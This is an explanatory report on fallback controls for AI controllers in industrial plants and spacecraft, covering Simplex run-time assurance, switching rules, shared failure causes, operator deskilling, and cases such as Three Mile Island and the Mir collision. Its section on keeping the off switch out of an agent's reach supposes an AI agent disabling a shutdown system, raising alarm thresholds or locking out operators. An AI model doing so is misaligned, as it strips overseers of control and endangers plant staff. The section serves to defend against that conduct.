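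The fallback needs time to stabilise the process, because liquid keeps flowing and a spacecraft keeps turning after the switch. Control should return to the AI only when the process is well inside its limits, usually after a minimum wait. Otherwise the two controllers may pass control back and forth every few seconds. Engineers should also compare what the AI proposed with what the equipment did. *Who Improves the Robot?* notes that frequent corrections by a safety filter can conceal an unsafe controller.

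### Output limits, interlocks and safety instrumented systems

Some protections work without a handover. An output limit reduces an excessive command to an allowed value, as InnoCube's software does with wheel speed and torque. The AI stays in control but can do less damage. An interlock blocks or forces an action under a fixed condition. For example, it may prevent a pump from starting while its outlet valve is shut. The ENEOS tower has both kinds of protection around its AI.

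A safety instrumented system can stop the process even if the normal controls have failed. A typical system that protects against high pressure has three sensors of its own and shuts off the feed if any two read too high. Air pressure holds the shut-off valve open against a spring, so the spring also closes the valve if the air supply fails. The system needs no information from the AI, and engineers can test it without understanding how the AI makes decisions.

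These systems are designed to act only when the process is near a dangerous limit, and they usually stop production. Operators would often prefer protection that takes over earlier and keeps the plant running.

### Run-time assurance and the Simplex architecture

Run-time assurance monitors a controller while it works and intervenes before it can cause harm. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed as a safe way to test new controllers and update control software on running equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

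- **The advanced controller** performs well but has no guarantee of safety. It can be a neural network.
- **The trusted controller** is simple enough for engineers to verify and may perform less well.
- **The decision module** determines which of the two controls the equipment.

Engineers can use the architecture without proving anything about the neural network, as long as they verify the trusted controller and the decision module. The trusted controller does not have to do everything the AI does because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, it only has to maintain or recover safety.

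Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery systems from reversionary systems. A recovery system prevents one kind of accident and does not replace the AI. For example, Auto GCAS keeps military aircraft from hitting the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its backup as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. A reversionary system hands the whole job to another controller that can complete the mission.

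Run-time assurance can also filter commands instead of switching controllers. A filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible and can enforce several limits at once. But it needs access to low-level commands and may have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, add that filters can cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands.

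### The switching rule

The decision module has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. For example, if a tank is filled to one centimetre below the brim with its inlet wide open, and the valve takes a minute to close, the tank will overflow whatever the controller does.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the rule formally. Let x be the present state of the equipment, u the action that the AI proposes, and η the time until the next decision. U is the set of unsafe states. R is the set of recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can keep the equipment safe indefinitely. The decision module switches to the trusted controller if

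Reach≤η(x, u) ∩ U ≠ ∅, or Reach=η(x, u) ⊄ R

Reach≤η(x, u) contains every state the equipment could pass through before the next decision if it carried out u. Reach=η(x, u) contains every state it could be in when that decision comes. So the module switches if the AI's action could make the equipment unsafe before the next decision, or leave it in a state from which the trusted controller cannot rescue it.

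A system that follows this rule stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state. At each decision, either the AI's action leads safely to another recoverable state, or the trusted controller takes over from the current state, which is already recoverable. The same argument then applies to the next decision.

Calculating every reachable state can take too long, so Damare and colleagues instead use a barrier certificate, a function h of the state that is negative in unsafe states and zero or more everywhere else. Engineers must also prove that h can't fall below zero while the trusted controller is in charge. The decision module predicts h one step ahead, subtracts the largest possible error in the prediction, and switches to the trusted controller if the result is zero or less. It also switches if one more step could take the equipment outside the range in which the calculation is valid.

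Control returns to the AI when the equipment is well inside that range and

h ≥ m × η × |rate of change of h|

Here m is a number of steps that the engineers choose. At its present rate of change, h would then take at least m steps to reach zero. This return rule prevents needless switching. Safety does not depend on it, because the switching rule applies again at once.

Damare and colleagues tested their design on a simulated microgrid, which is a small local power network. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels, and a conventional controller was the fallback. The design kept the microgrid safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network.

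The main drawback of a Simplex design is that it can be too cautious. If engineers can prove only a small set of states recoverable, the decision module has to remove the AI from control in many situations where it would have done no harm. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem with a system that has several trusted controllers and chooses the one that suits the situation. The system stayed safe when they injected faults, though they developed it for mobile robots rather than spacecraft or industrial plants.

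### A tank with a 4-metre limit

Suppose that the liquid in a tank must not rise above 4 metres, and that its level can rise by at most 0.005 metres a second. The level may go on rising at this rate until the fallback has taken effect. The fallback must therefore start to act at or below

4 − 0.005 × response time in seconds

An automatic fallback that needs 60 seconds must act at 4 − 0.3 = 3.7 metres, while a person who needs 10 minutes must act at 4 − 3 = 1 metre.

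The AI can use 92.5 percent of the tank's permitted depth with the automatic fallback, but only 25 percent if a person is the only fallback, because the other three metres have to stay empty to give the person time to respond. If the person needed more than 13 minutes 20 seconds to respond, even an empty tank would not leave enough time.

The automatic figure assumes that the monitor reads the level continuously. If it takes a reading every 10 seconds, the level could rise another 5 centimetres between readings, so the fallback must act at 3.65 metres. This margin is the fastest rate of change multiplied by the time between decisions, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes as a common way to set it.

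These thresholds allow for the worst case. If the level usually rises at a fifth of its maximum speed, a person called at 1 metre has 50 minutes, and most of the calls will be unnecessary. If the plant fitted a narrower inlet pipe that halved the maximum speed, the person could be called at 2.5 metres instead. Or the plant could use both fallbacks, with an alarm at 3 metres and the automatic valve at 3.7. At the usual speed, the operator would have 11 minutes 40 seconds to deal with the problem before the valve acted. At the maximum speed, they would have only 2 minutes 20 seconds, and the valve would have to prevent the overflow.

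### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Very few fallbacks have had to take over from a learned controller in space. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu et al., 2026) reviewed 203 papers on applying reinforcement learning to spacecraft. Only three reported tests in orbit, and these covered two flights. On one of them, InnoCube's, the Safety Cage never had to act.

The other flight used Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. On its first attempt to return to its dock under learned control, the robot triggered a safe recovery. The second attempt succeeded, but an operator had to start it. This shows a fallback working in orbit, but a single recovery gives little idea of how often it would work.

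The satellite that Hobbs and colleagues studied did not test a handover. In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced what appears to be the same flight (AFRL, 2026). Its watchdog and safety guardrails ran in "shadow mode", meaning they had no control and only showed how they would have responded. Hobbs and colleagues have published the watchdog's results but left the guardrails' results for later work.

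Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with more of the satellite's hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands and showed that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. A fallback would not have been a good substitute for finding these faults before launch.

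*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested a similar protection on a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed purity targets for the column's two products. A rule-based gate then simulated the next 30 minutes from a copy of the column's state and checked nine limits. If the simulation broke a limit, the gate rejected the proposal and used the last accepted targets.

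At the normal operating point, the gate blocked none of the language model's 120 proposals. At two other points, it blocked 23 and 25 out of 120. With the gate, the worst accumulated purity error fell from 11.46 to 0.77 at one of these points and from 9.48 to 0.60 at the other, compared with about 0.38 for a conventional model predictive controller. The gate prevented serious damage but did not make the language model as good as the conventional controller. In some runs, the model stopped aiming for the required purity. Changing one line of its instructions reduced these cases from six in ten to none.

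In a larger set of 250 runs, the gate intervened 590 times. In 534 of these cases, the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so even a sensible proposal could fail the check. In a real plant, operators might soon bypass a gate that kept rejecting good proposals. Rosenthal concludes that engineers have to design the product specification, the safety limits and the gate together. The gate also had an unrealistic advantage because it predicted the column's behaviour with an exact copy of the simulated column, whereas a model of a real plant would contain errors.

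### The four fallbacks compared

| Fallback | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional automation | Tuned control loops that are ready to take over, with working sensors and valves | The process has moved outside the range that the loops can handle, or a hardware fault affects them too |
| Safe state | A condition that the equipment can reach in time and then hold | The shutdown itself causes damage, or power or cooling runs out during the wait |
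| Second autonomous system | Different software and sensors, and a rule for settling disagreements | It makes the same mistake as the first system, or the rule selects the wrong one |
| Person | A clear alarm, reliable readings, authority, time and practice | The person acts too late, misunderstands the fault or cannot keep up the work |

Conventional automation is usually the best first fallback in a plant, because it reacts quickly and keeps production going. But it has to be complete enough for the job. Alhazmi's simulated plant often tripped with only its basic regulators running, but never with a full set of conventional loops. A company that removes the full set after installing AI may therefore be left with a poor fallback.

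A safe state is the simplest fallback if the equipment has one, and it gives people time to work out what went wrong. A second autonomous system is most useful where the equipment can't stop and people are too slow, but it costs more to build and test. A person is best at handling slow faults that the designers did not foresee. As the tank example shows, relying on a person for fast faults can leave most of the equipment's operating range unusable.

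### Systems that cannot stop safely

A spacecraft can't wait in safe mode during a landing, and some equipment on the ground has a similar problem. A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 percent of full power, so cooling has to continue after shutdown. Spacecraft cabins also have to stay pressurized, and mines have to stay ventilated.

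Such systems must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault. This takes more equipment than shutting down does. If two computers disagree, one of them is wrong, which is enough to trigger a shutdown, but the disagreement doesn't identify the faulty one. With three computers, the two that agree can outvote the third and keep the system running.

For functions whose loss would be catastrophic on a crewed spacecraft, NASA recommends backup systems, fault tolerance and tests that cover all safety-critical code. These tests give less assurance for a neural network than for conventional software. A few test runs can execute every line of a network's code without showing how the network will respond to a new input, because its behaviour depends mainly on the numbers it learned. It is usually easier to provide a conventional fallback that can finish the task.

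### Shared causes of failure

A backup is of little use if the fault that disables the main controller also disables the backup. Suppose the level sensor in the tank sticks at 2 metres while the tank is filling. The AI keeps the inlet open because it calculates that there is plenty of room. If the decision module uses the same sensor, it never switches to the backup, and the tank overflows even though both programs work as designed. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of this problem when a safety filter uses the same corrupted camera images or map as the controller it checks. DART's collision-avoidance routine failed for the same reason.

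Shared causes can cancel much of the benefit of having several sensors. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 percent chance of failing to detect high pressure, and a shutdown requires two of them to work. If their failures are independent, the chance that the shutdown fails is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,400. Now suppose that 5 percent of each sensor's failures come from something that affects all three, such as a calibration mistake. This adds a chance of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 that they all fail together. The total rises to about one in 1,300, and most of it comes from the shared cause. A fourth sensor of the same kind would hardly help, but one that works on a different principle might.

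The fallback and the AI can also share a computer, a power supply, a network or a process model. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. That protection requires the trusted controller and the decision module to run correctly. If all three run on the same computer and it stops, the system cannot switch to the trusted controller. Engineers therefore put the most important protection on separate hardware, with its own sensors and power.

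### Three Mile Island and the wrong override

People can also defeat a fallback that is working. The best-known case, which involved only conventional automation, happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A week later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a preliminary timeline in *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979).

In the Three Mile Island accident, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down, followed within seconds by the reactor. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the cooling system and should have closed about 15 seconds after the accident began, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped as steam. Control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

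After two minutes, falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which correctly began to inject water. But the operators had no instrument that measured the water level over the reactor core. They relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level was rising because steam bubbles elsewhere were pushing water into the tank, so the operators thought there was too much water. They had been trained not to let the system fill completely, since this would make the pressure hard to control.

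The operators stopped one emergency pump after about four and a half minutes and another after ten and a half. An emergency pump was running again a minute or so later, but for the next few hours they ran the injection only on and off, apparently still guided by the misleading level. They switched off the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating, in two stages, 75 and 100 minutes after the start. The core began to overheat shortly afterwards and partly melted. The NRC reports that the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on health.

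The operators had misdiagnosed the fault, and the reading they trusted supported the diagnosis. They had well over an hour to correct their mistake before the core began to overheat, so a slow response was not the main problem. More time helps only if people also get information that can show them they are wrong.

The NRC told the owners of similar reactors to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety actions, but it allowed operators to end the emergency injection under certain conditions. Under one option, they could stop the emergency pumps after at least 20 minutes if the cooling water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit (28 degrees Celsius) below its boiling point. If the margin later fell below 50 degrees Fahrenheit, they had to restart the injection. They also had to check pressure and other readings, not only the pressurizer level.

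These conditions work like the return rule in a Simplex system, because they end the emergency action only once measurements show a margin of safety. They still let people intervene, which mattered at Three Mile Island too, where operators took two steps that no automatic system had taken. Eight minutes into the accident, they opened valves that somebody had left shut and restored water to the steam generators. About 2.3 hours into the accident, they closed a second valve and stopped the leak.

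The automation also had faults. An automatic pump moved radioactive water from the reactor building into a neighbouring one, where some of it overflowed. The NRC asked owners whether they had interlocks to prevent such transfers when radiation was high.

### Keeping the off switch out of an AI agent's reach

A program that only sets two valves can choose bad settings, but it can't rewrite the interlock that stops it. A general-purpose AI agent can write and run code, change settings and send messages. If it has enough access to a plant's network, it could raise an alarm threshold, disable a watchdog or lock operators out of their accounts.

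An agent instructed to maximise production might disable a shutdown system that keeps stopping the plant because it treats the system as a fault to repair, even if it has no wish to survive. It could also disable the system because an attacker gave it false instructions, or because it changed the wrong setting by mistake. Telling the agent to leave the shutdown system alone provides some protection, but not if the agent misunderstands or ignores the instruction.

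The switch that passes control to the fallback has to work without the AI agent's cooperation. It could be a relay that cuts the agent's connection to the equipment, or a separate computer on which the agent has no account. The agent must not be able to alter the sensor readings that trigger the switch, and operators must be able to see those readings without going through the agent. *Towards Safe World Models* cites protections for software agents as an example of keeping control separate. Engineers using the same approach on physical equipment would also have to show that the observations are trustworthy, that the protection has the authority to intervene, and that it can act before the hazard does harm.

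Switching off an AI agent must also start the fallback. If the agent's last command opened the inlet of a tank, disconnecting the agent leaves the inlet open and the tank filling. In a safer design, the agent sends a signal every few seconds, and the inlet closes if the signal stops, whether because an operator disconnected the agent or because it crashed.

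## Whether people can still operate the system by hand

The last fallback is usually a person, and automation tends to make that person less ready to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, mainly for process plants with conventional automation. Its reasoning touches on four things people need to operate a system by hand: attention to notice a failure, an understanding of what the equipment is doing at that moment, practised skill, and enough staff and instruments to do the work.

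### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who see operators as unreliable try to automate as much of their work as possible. Operators then keep whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Mostly they have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge gave six reasons why they may do this badly:

1. **Skill fades without use.** An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again.
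2. **Knowledge fades too.** People remember best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which a classroom cannot replace.
3. **Understanding the current state takes time.** Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no such preparation.
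4. **People cannot watch for rare events.** After about half an hour, even a motivated person stops paying effective attention to a display on which little happens. An automatic alarm has to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.
5. **People cannot check a fast computer's decisions as it makes them.** The owner installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account.
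6. **The takeover comes at a bad moment.** Something is probably wrong with the process already, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. The problem can also stay hidden for years. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned their skills under manual control, and that later operators would lack them. The ENEOS tower may have this problem now, because anyone who has joined since January 2022 has seen the AI set its valves most of the time.

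Bainbridge drew on earlier studies rather than a new experiment. Researchers have since measured several of these effects, and not all of the results support her argument.

### Attention to notice a failure

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. They flew with different amounts of automation, and about every two minutes a researcher asked what they were thinking about.

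The pilots thought about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time when the autopilot was flying, 11.7 percent when they steered by hand with a display showing which way to steer, and 6.9 percent when they had neither aid.

Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more mistakes when they had to navigate without the flight computer. The correlation was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With only 16 pilots, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The cause is also uncertain. Inattention may weaken a pilot's navigation, or pilots who navigate poorly may be more likely to leave navigation to the computer.

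An attentive operator can still miss a fault if the automation compensates for it. Suppose a controller holds a tank's level steady with an inlet valve that is 40 percent open. The tank starts to leak, and as the leak grows, the controller opens the valve by another 5 percentage points every hour. The level stays normal for 12 hours, until the valve is fully open, and then begins to fall. An operator could see the change within an hour or two by watching the valve, but would get no warning from the level. Bainbridge therefore wanted automation to report such unusual movements and to fail obviously.

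### Understanding what the equipment is doing

Operators can lose track of a process when software chooses the actions. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. With more automation, people and equipment perform better together while the automation works, but people perform worse when it fails.

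Onnasch and three colleagues tested this idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked the results from lowest to highest, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means a measure always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
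| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These scores show how consistently each measure changed, not by how much. They support the trade-off, but results varied widely between experiments, and three of the nine that measured manual performance after a failure found no evidence of harm.

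Manual performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. In experiments with this kind of automation, the score for manual performance averaged −0.90, but only two of them appear to have measured it, which is a weak basis for a design rule. The idea is still plausible, since someone who chooses each action has to keep track of the process. If it is right, an AI that forecasts electricity demand does less harm to operators' readiness than one that sets valves.

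Most of the people in these experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power station. The crews' awareness improved with more automation, and their performance during failures did not get worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

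Wickens and colleagues dispute this conclusion. In that experiment, a valve failed, but the software that helped crews carry out written procedures kept working. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings were. The crews' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them less involved. Wickens and colleagues were defending their own theory, but their point about the valve is sound. Crews that can handle a plant fault with working software may still struggle without it.

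Other work in realistic settings has found encouraging results when the automation keeps working. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, studied a complex control task and found that people reported less workload with more automation, in both normal and disrupted operation. Performance also varied least at the highest level of automation.

For spacecraft, the closest experiment of this kind is by Li, Wickens and colleagues, who had people control a simulated robotic arm in routine conditions and when something went wrong. The 2014 meta-analysis included a study by the same team, apparently this one, and its trade-off was the strongest of any it covered. Routine performance rose with every increase in automation, while awareness fell.

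Control-room research normally requires experts, which makes it hard to collect more data. The NRC has developed nuclear control-room experiments that use novices instead. Researchers can learn from novices which tasks are difficult, but not how quickly experienced operators lose their skills.

### Practised skill

The airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment had kept some manual skills much better than others. They could still steer, although only 2 of the 16 said they even sometimes practised flying without guidance. During arrivals, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases when they steered without any guidance and in 1 of 48 with the autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

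The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. The researchers switched off the flight computer and had them navigate from radio beacons and paper charts. Nearly all of them could still operate the radio equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three went below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

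The researchers also disabled the warnings that normally identify a broken instrument. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. In another test, every airspeed reading was false. Fifteen pilots slowed until the stall warning went off, and half the group triggered it at least four times.

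Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots before they began using automation, so the results cannot show how much each skill had declined. The copilot in the simulator had also agreed not to mention problems that a copilot on a real flight would point out. However, an experiment published in 1971 showed the same pattern. Its pilots trained until they were proficient and then stopped flying for four months. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising faults.

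Bainbridge expected people to lose their fine control of a process, but the pilots' results suggest that well-learned physical skills last longer than the ability to work out what is happening. An operator at the ENEOS tower would probably remember how to set a valve after several years, but may find it harder to judge how far to move it when rain cools the tower, or to recognise that a level reading is wrong.

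### Evidence from another field: endoscopists and AI

These experiments concern conventional automation. Researchers have also tested doctors who used AI and then worked without it, although medicine is very different from running a plant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies only one study with direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declined. That study was of endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera.

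*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, which in late 2021 began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres used it for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after its introduction. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations before they began using AI and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The true drop probably lies between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

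The AI may not have caused this drop. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the before and after groups of patients differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected. Budzyń and colleagues also did not report how long the endoscopists spent looking, which affects how much they find.

A newer trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after losing access to it. Less experienced endoscopists went from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted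 for factors such as the patients' ages.

The Norwegian results still allow for a modest decline. Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by up to 24 percent or risen by up to 12 percent. The Polish estimate was a 31 percent fall in the odds, although the two studies counted different growths. Together, they leave it uncertain whether a few months of AI use weakens this skill. Searching images for growths is also more like monitoring a display than controlling a reactor, and neither study lasted long enough to show what happens to people who have relied on AI for most of their careers.

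### Enough staff and instruments

A skilled and alert operator can still have too many valves to handle. Suppose a plant has 200 control loops, each needing an adjustment every 15 minutes, and that walking to a valve, setting it and checking the result takes five minutes. The plant would need 800 adjustments an hour. One person can make 12, so the plant would need 67 people on every shift. Few plants employ that many, so a plant usually cannot operate for long without its conventional automation.

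SANS, a cybersecurity training company, asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without central control from a DCS or SCADA system (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Only 15 percent said yes, 34 percent said partly, and 40 percent did not know. The remaining 11 percent presumably said no.

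The companies' security chiefs were much more confident. All who answered expected production to continue if an attacker took over the company's office computer systems. Of those, 38 percent expected to run indefinitely with the industrial systems cut off from the rest of the network, and 62 percent expected to manage temporarily with manual controls.

SANS cautions that it surveyed fewer security chiefs than practitioners. The two groups also answered different questions. The chiefs considered an attack on office systems, which may leave a plant's controls working, while the practitioners considered losing the central controls for more than two days. So a chief who expects to manage "temporarily" may not disagree with an engineer who doubts the plant could last 48 hours. But few of the chiefs have tested their expectations. Only 14 percent reported routine technical tests, and 43 percent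 described their testing as improvised or missing major elements.

The practitioners' answers are weak evidence about dependence on AI. A plant that lost only its AI would keep its DCS, alarms and control loops, so far more than 15 percent could probably continue operating. Respondents were also judging their own sites, and SANS has a commercial interest in the subject. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that seven security vendors sponsored the survey.

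The survey also suggests that very few people at a plant often hold the necessary knowledge. Sixty-eight percent of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response to an incident or create a severe operational risk, and only 5 percent reported no reliance on so few people. Bainbridge's concern about a skilled generation leaving therefore applies to many plants long before they install AI, because a plant that appears able to operate by hand could lose that ability when two people retire.

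Operators also need readings that remain available when the automation fails. Those who are used to computer displays may lose them in an emergency and be out of practice at reading anything else. Bainbridge relayed a suggestion that designers wire the most important readings directly to the control room and use software only for the detail. At a plant without such displays, staff have to depend on gauges mounted on the equipment if the distributed control system (DCS) fails.

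### Drills, manual periods, simulators and shared decisions

Companies that rehearse for failures expect to recover faster. Among companies in the SANS survey that tested their plans at least once a year and had fully included control systems in their business continuity plans, 46 percent said they could restart their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27 percent of all respondents. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that organisations whose exercises included frontline technicians were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness. These figures reflect opinions about readiness, and well-run companies may simply do more exercises.

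Many exercises leave out the people who would have to operate the plant. The security chiefs said that office IT security staff must attend 83 percent of their discussion exercises, compared with 58 percent for plant managers and frontline operators.

A drill can also be too predictable. The airline pilots who had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better in the three instrument failures than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suggest that airline training may cover only a few familiar faults. Bainbridge had similarly argued that trainers cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, but can teach people to reason from what they know about the process.

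Bainbridge also suggested that operators should control the process themselves for a short period in every shift. The evidence for this is mixed. The 16 pilots' recent practice had no significant effect on how accurately they flew by hand, though the group was too small to rule out an effect. Casner and colleagues still recommend more practice without steering commands on the display, because pilots who follow them get little practice reading the instruments.

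Plant operators likewise practise control when they switch the AI off and choose the settings themselves, but not when they only type in the settings it recommends. At the ENEOS tower, one manual hour in each eight-hour shift would give operators about four rounds of adjustments and lose roughly an eighth of the steam savings. A plant could make the practice safer by scheduling it in calm conditions, but operators would then learn little about handling difficult ones.

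Simulators let people practise failures that would be dangerous in a real plant. According to Bainbridge, a primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators may help pilots keep up their navigation and diagnosis skills. A company that trained its AI in a simulator already has much of what it needs to train operators, although they would learn the simulator's errors too.

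Designers can also keep operators involved in decisions. Onnasch and colleagues recommended this where manual takeover is a serious concern, even though it gives up some of the benefit of automation. ENEOS operators worked this way during the six months when the AI only advised. But Bainbridge warned that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and get no practice in working things out for themselves. If operators are to check the advice properly, the computer has to reason in a way and at a speed they can follow, which may make it less efficient. In one experiment Bainbridge cites, performance was worse with a computer's help because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

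A cheaper alternative is to teach people to monitor more actively, for example by predicting what the automation will do next and then checking whether it does. Casner and colleagues propose more active monitoring but doubt whether people can improve much, since it is hard to keep thinking about a system that almost never fails.

### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Some manual skills have little value once the fallback is automatic. Nobody trains to steer InnoCube by hand from second to second, since it has a conventional controller and can tumble safely. Bainbridge likewise thought an industrial plant should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap. If a failure does its damage within seconds, she argued, only an automatic response can help, and a company that cannot provide a reliable one should not build the process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

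Whether staff should practise manual control depends on how often they would need it and what would happen if they couldn't do it. If an AI controller stops twice a year and its automatic fallback fails once in every 100 attempts, a person would have to take over about once every 50 years. With monthly drills, staff would practise 600 times for each real emergency. Those drills are hard to justify if a failure would spoil a batch of rubber, but they may be worthwhile if it would release toxic gas and a person would have time to prevent the release.

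This calculation assumes that the fallback's failure rate is accurate. If the fallback shares a faulty sensor with the AI, a person may have to take over much more often. Operators who no longer practise setting valves therefore still need to recognise false readings and notice when the fallback has failed. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment were weak at this kind of diagnosis, which takes more practice to maintain than the physical skill.

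After an automatic shutdown, people may also have to restart the plant. Bainbridge noted that some plants automate normal operation and shutdown but leave start-up to the operators. If the AI keeps such a plant running steadily for years, its operators will have had hardly any practice at start-up, which may be one of their hardest jobs.

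## Cases in which automated control was lost or withdrawn

Surveys and drills show what companies expect their staff to manage, but a few organisations have lost an automated system, or given one up, and had to work without it. Nearly all of these cases involve conventional automation, such as a docking radar, remote switches, or the computers that send a factory its production orders, so they apply to AI only by analogy. Most were also more severe than losing only an AI controller would be. One case, from June 2026, involves AI, but it shows only how a model can become unavailable.

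### A manual docking trial at Mir

In the 1990s, uncrewed Progress cargo ships supplied the Russian space station Mir about every four months. They normally docked with Kurs, a Ukrainian system that measured distance and closing speed by radio and steered the ship in. According to NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*, Russia could no longer afford Kurs because of its money troubles and Ukraine's rising prices. Russia therefore began to replace it with TORU, an existing manual system that let a cosmonaut inside Mir steer the ship by remote control while watching a picture from the ship's camera.

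On 25 June 1997 (NASA's account says July), mission control had Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliev, test TORU on the freighter Progress M-34. The Kurs radar stayed off because controllers suspected it had spoiled the television picture in a trial that March, when another Progress flew past the station. Tsibliev therefore had no instrument readings of distance or speed and had to judge both from the size of Mir on the screen. The other crew members looked for the freighter through the windows but saw it only when it was already close.

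Speed is hard to judge this way, because an object's size on the screen is inversely proportional to its distance. At a steady speed, the station's image grows by only 11 percent as a ship closes from 1,000 metres to 900, but it doubles in the same amount of time between 200 metres and 100. A pilot who is approaching too fast may therefore not notice until there is little time left to brake. The freighter hit at roughly 3 metres a second, fast enough to cover 100 metres in about half a minute.

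The Progress ship missed the docking port, struck a solar array and punctured the hull of Mir's Spektr module. Two of the crew, Aleksandr Lazutkin and the American astronaut Michael Foale, cut the cables running through the hatchway to seal the module off. SpaceNews reports that this saved the rest of the station from a dangerous loss of pressure but left it with only about half its power, since Spektr's solar panels had fed Mir through those cables. In August, cosmonauts in spacesuits entered the airless module to reconnect the panels. Nobody lived or worked in Spektr again. Progress ships went on using the automated Kurs docking system for years.

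TORU had worked in September 1994, when Yuri Malenchenko used it to dock another Progress after the automatic system failed. The following month a crewed Soyuz began to swing sideways on its final approach, and its crew docked by hand, according to a NASA history of the Mir missions. That crew was aboard the ship it was steering, while Tsibliev had to steer the Progress remotely from Mir. He had also been in orbit for more than four months, so any training he had on the ground was at least that old.

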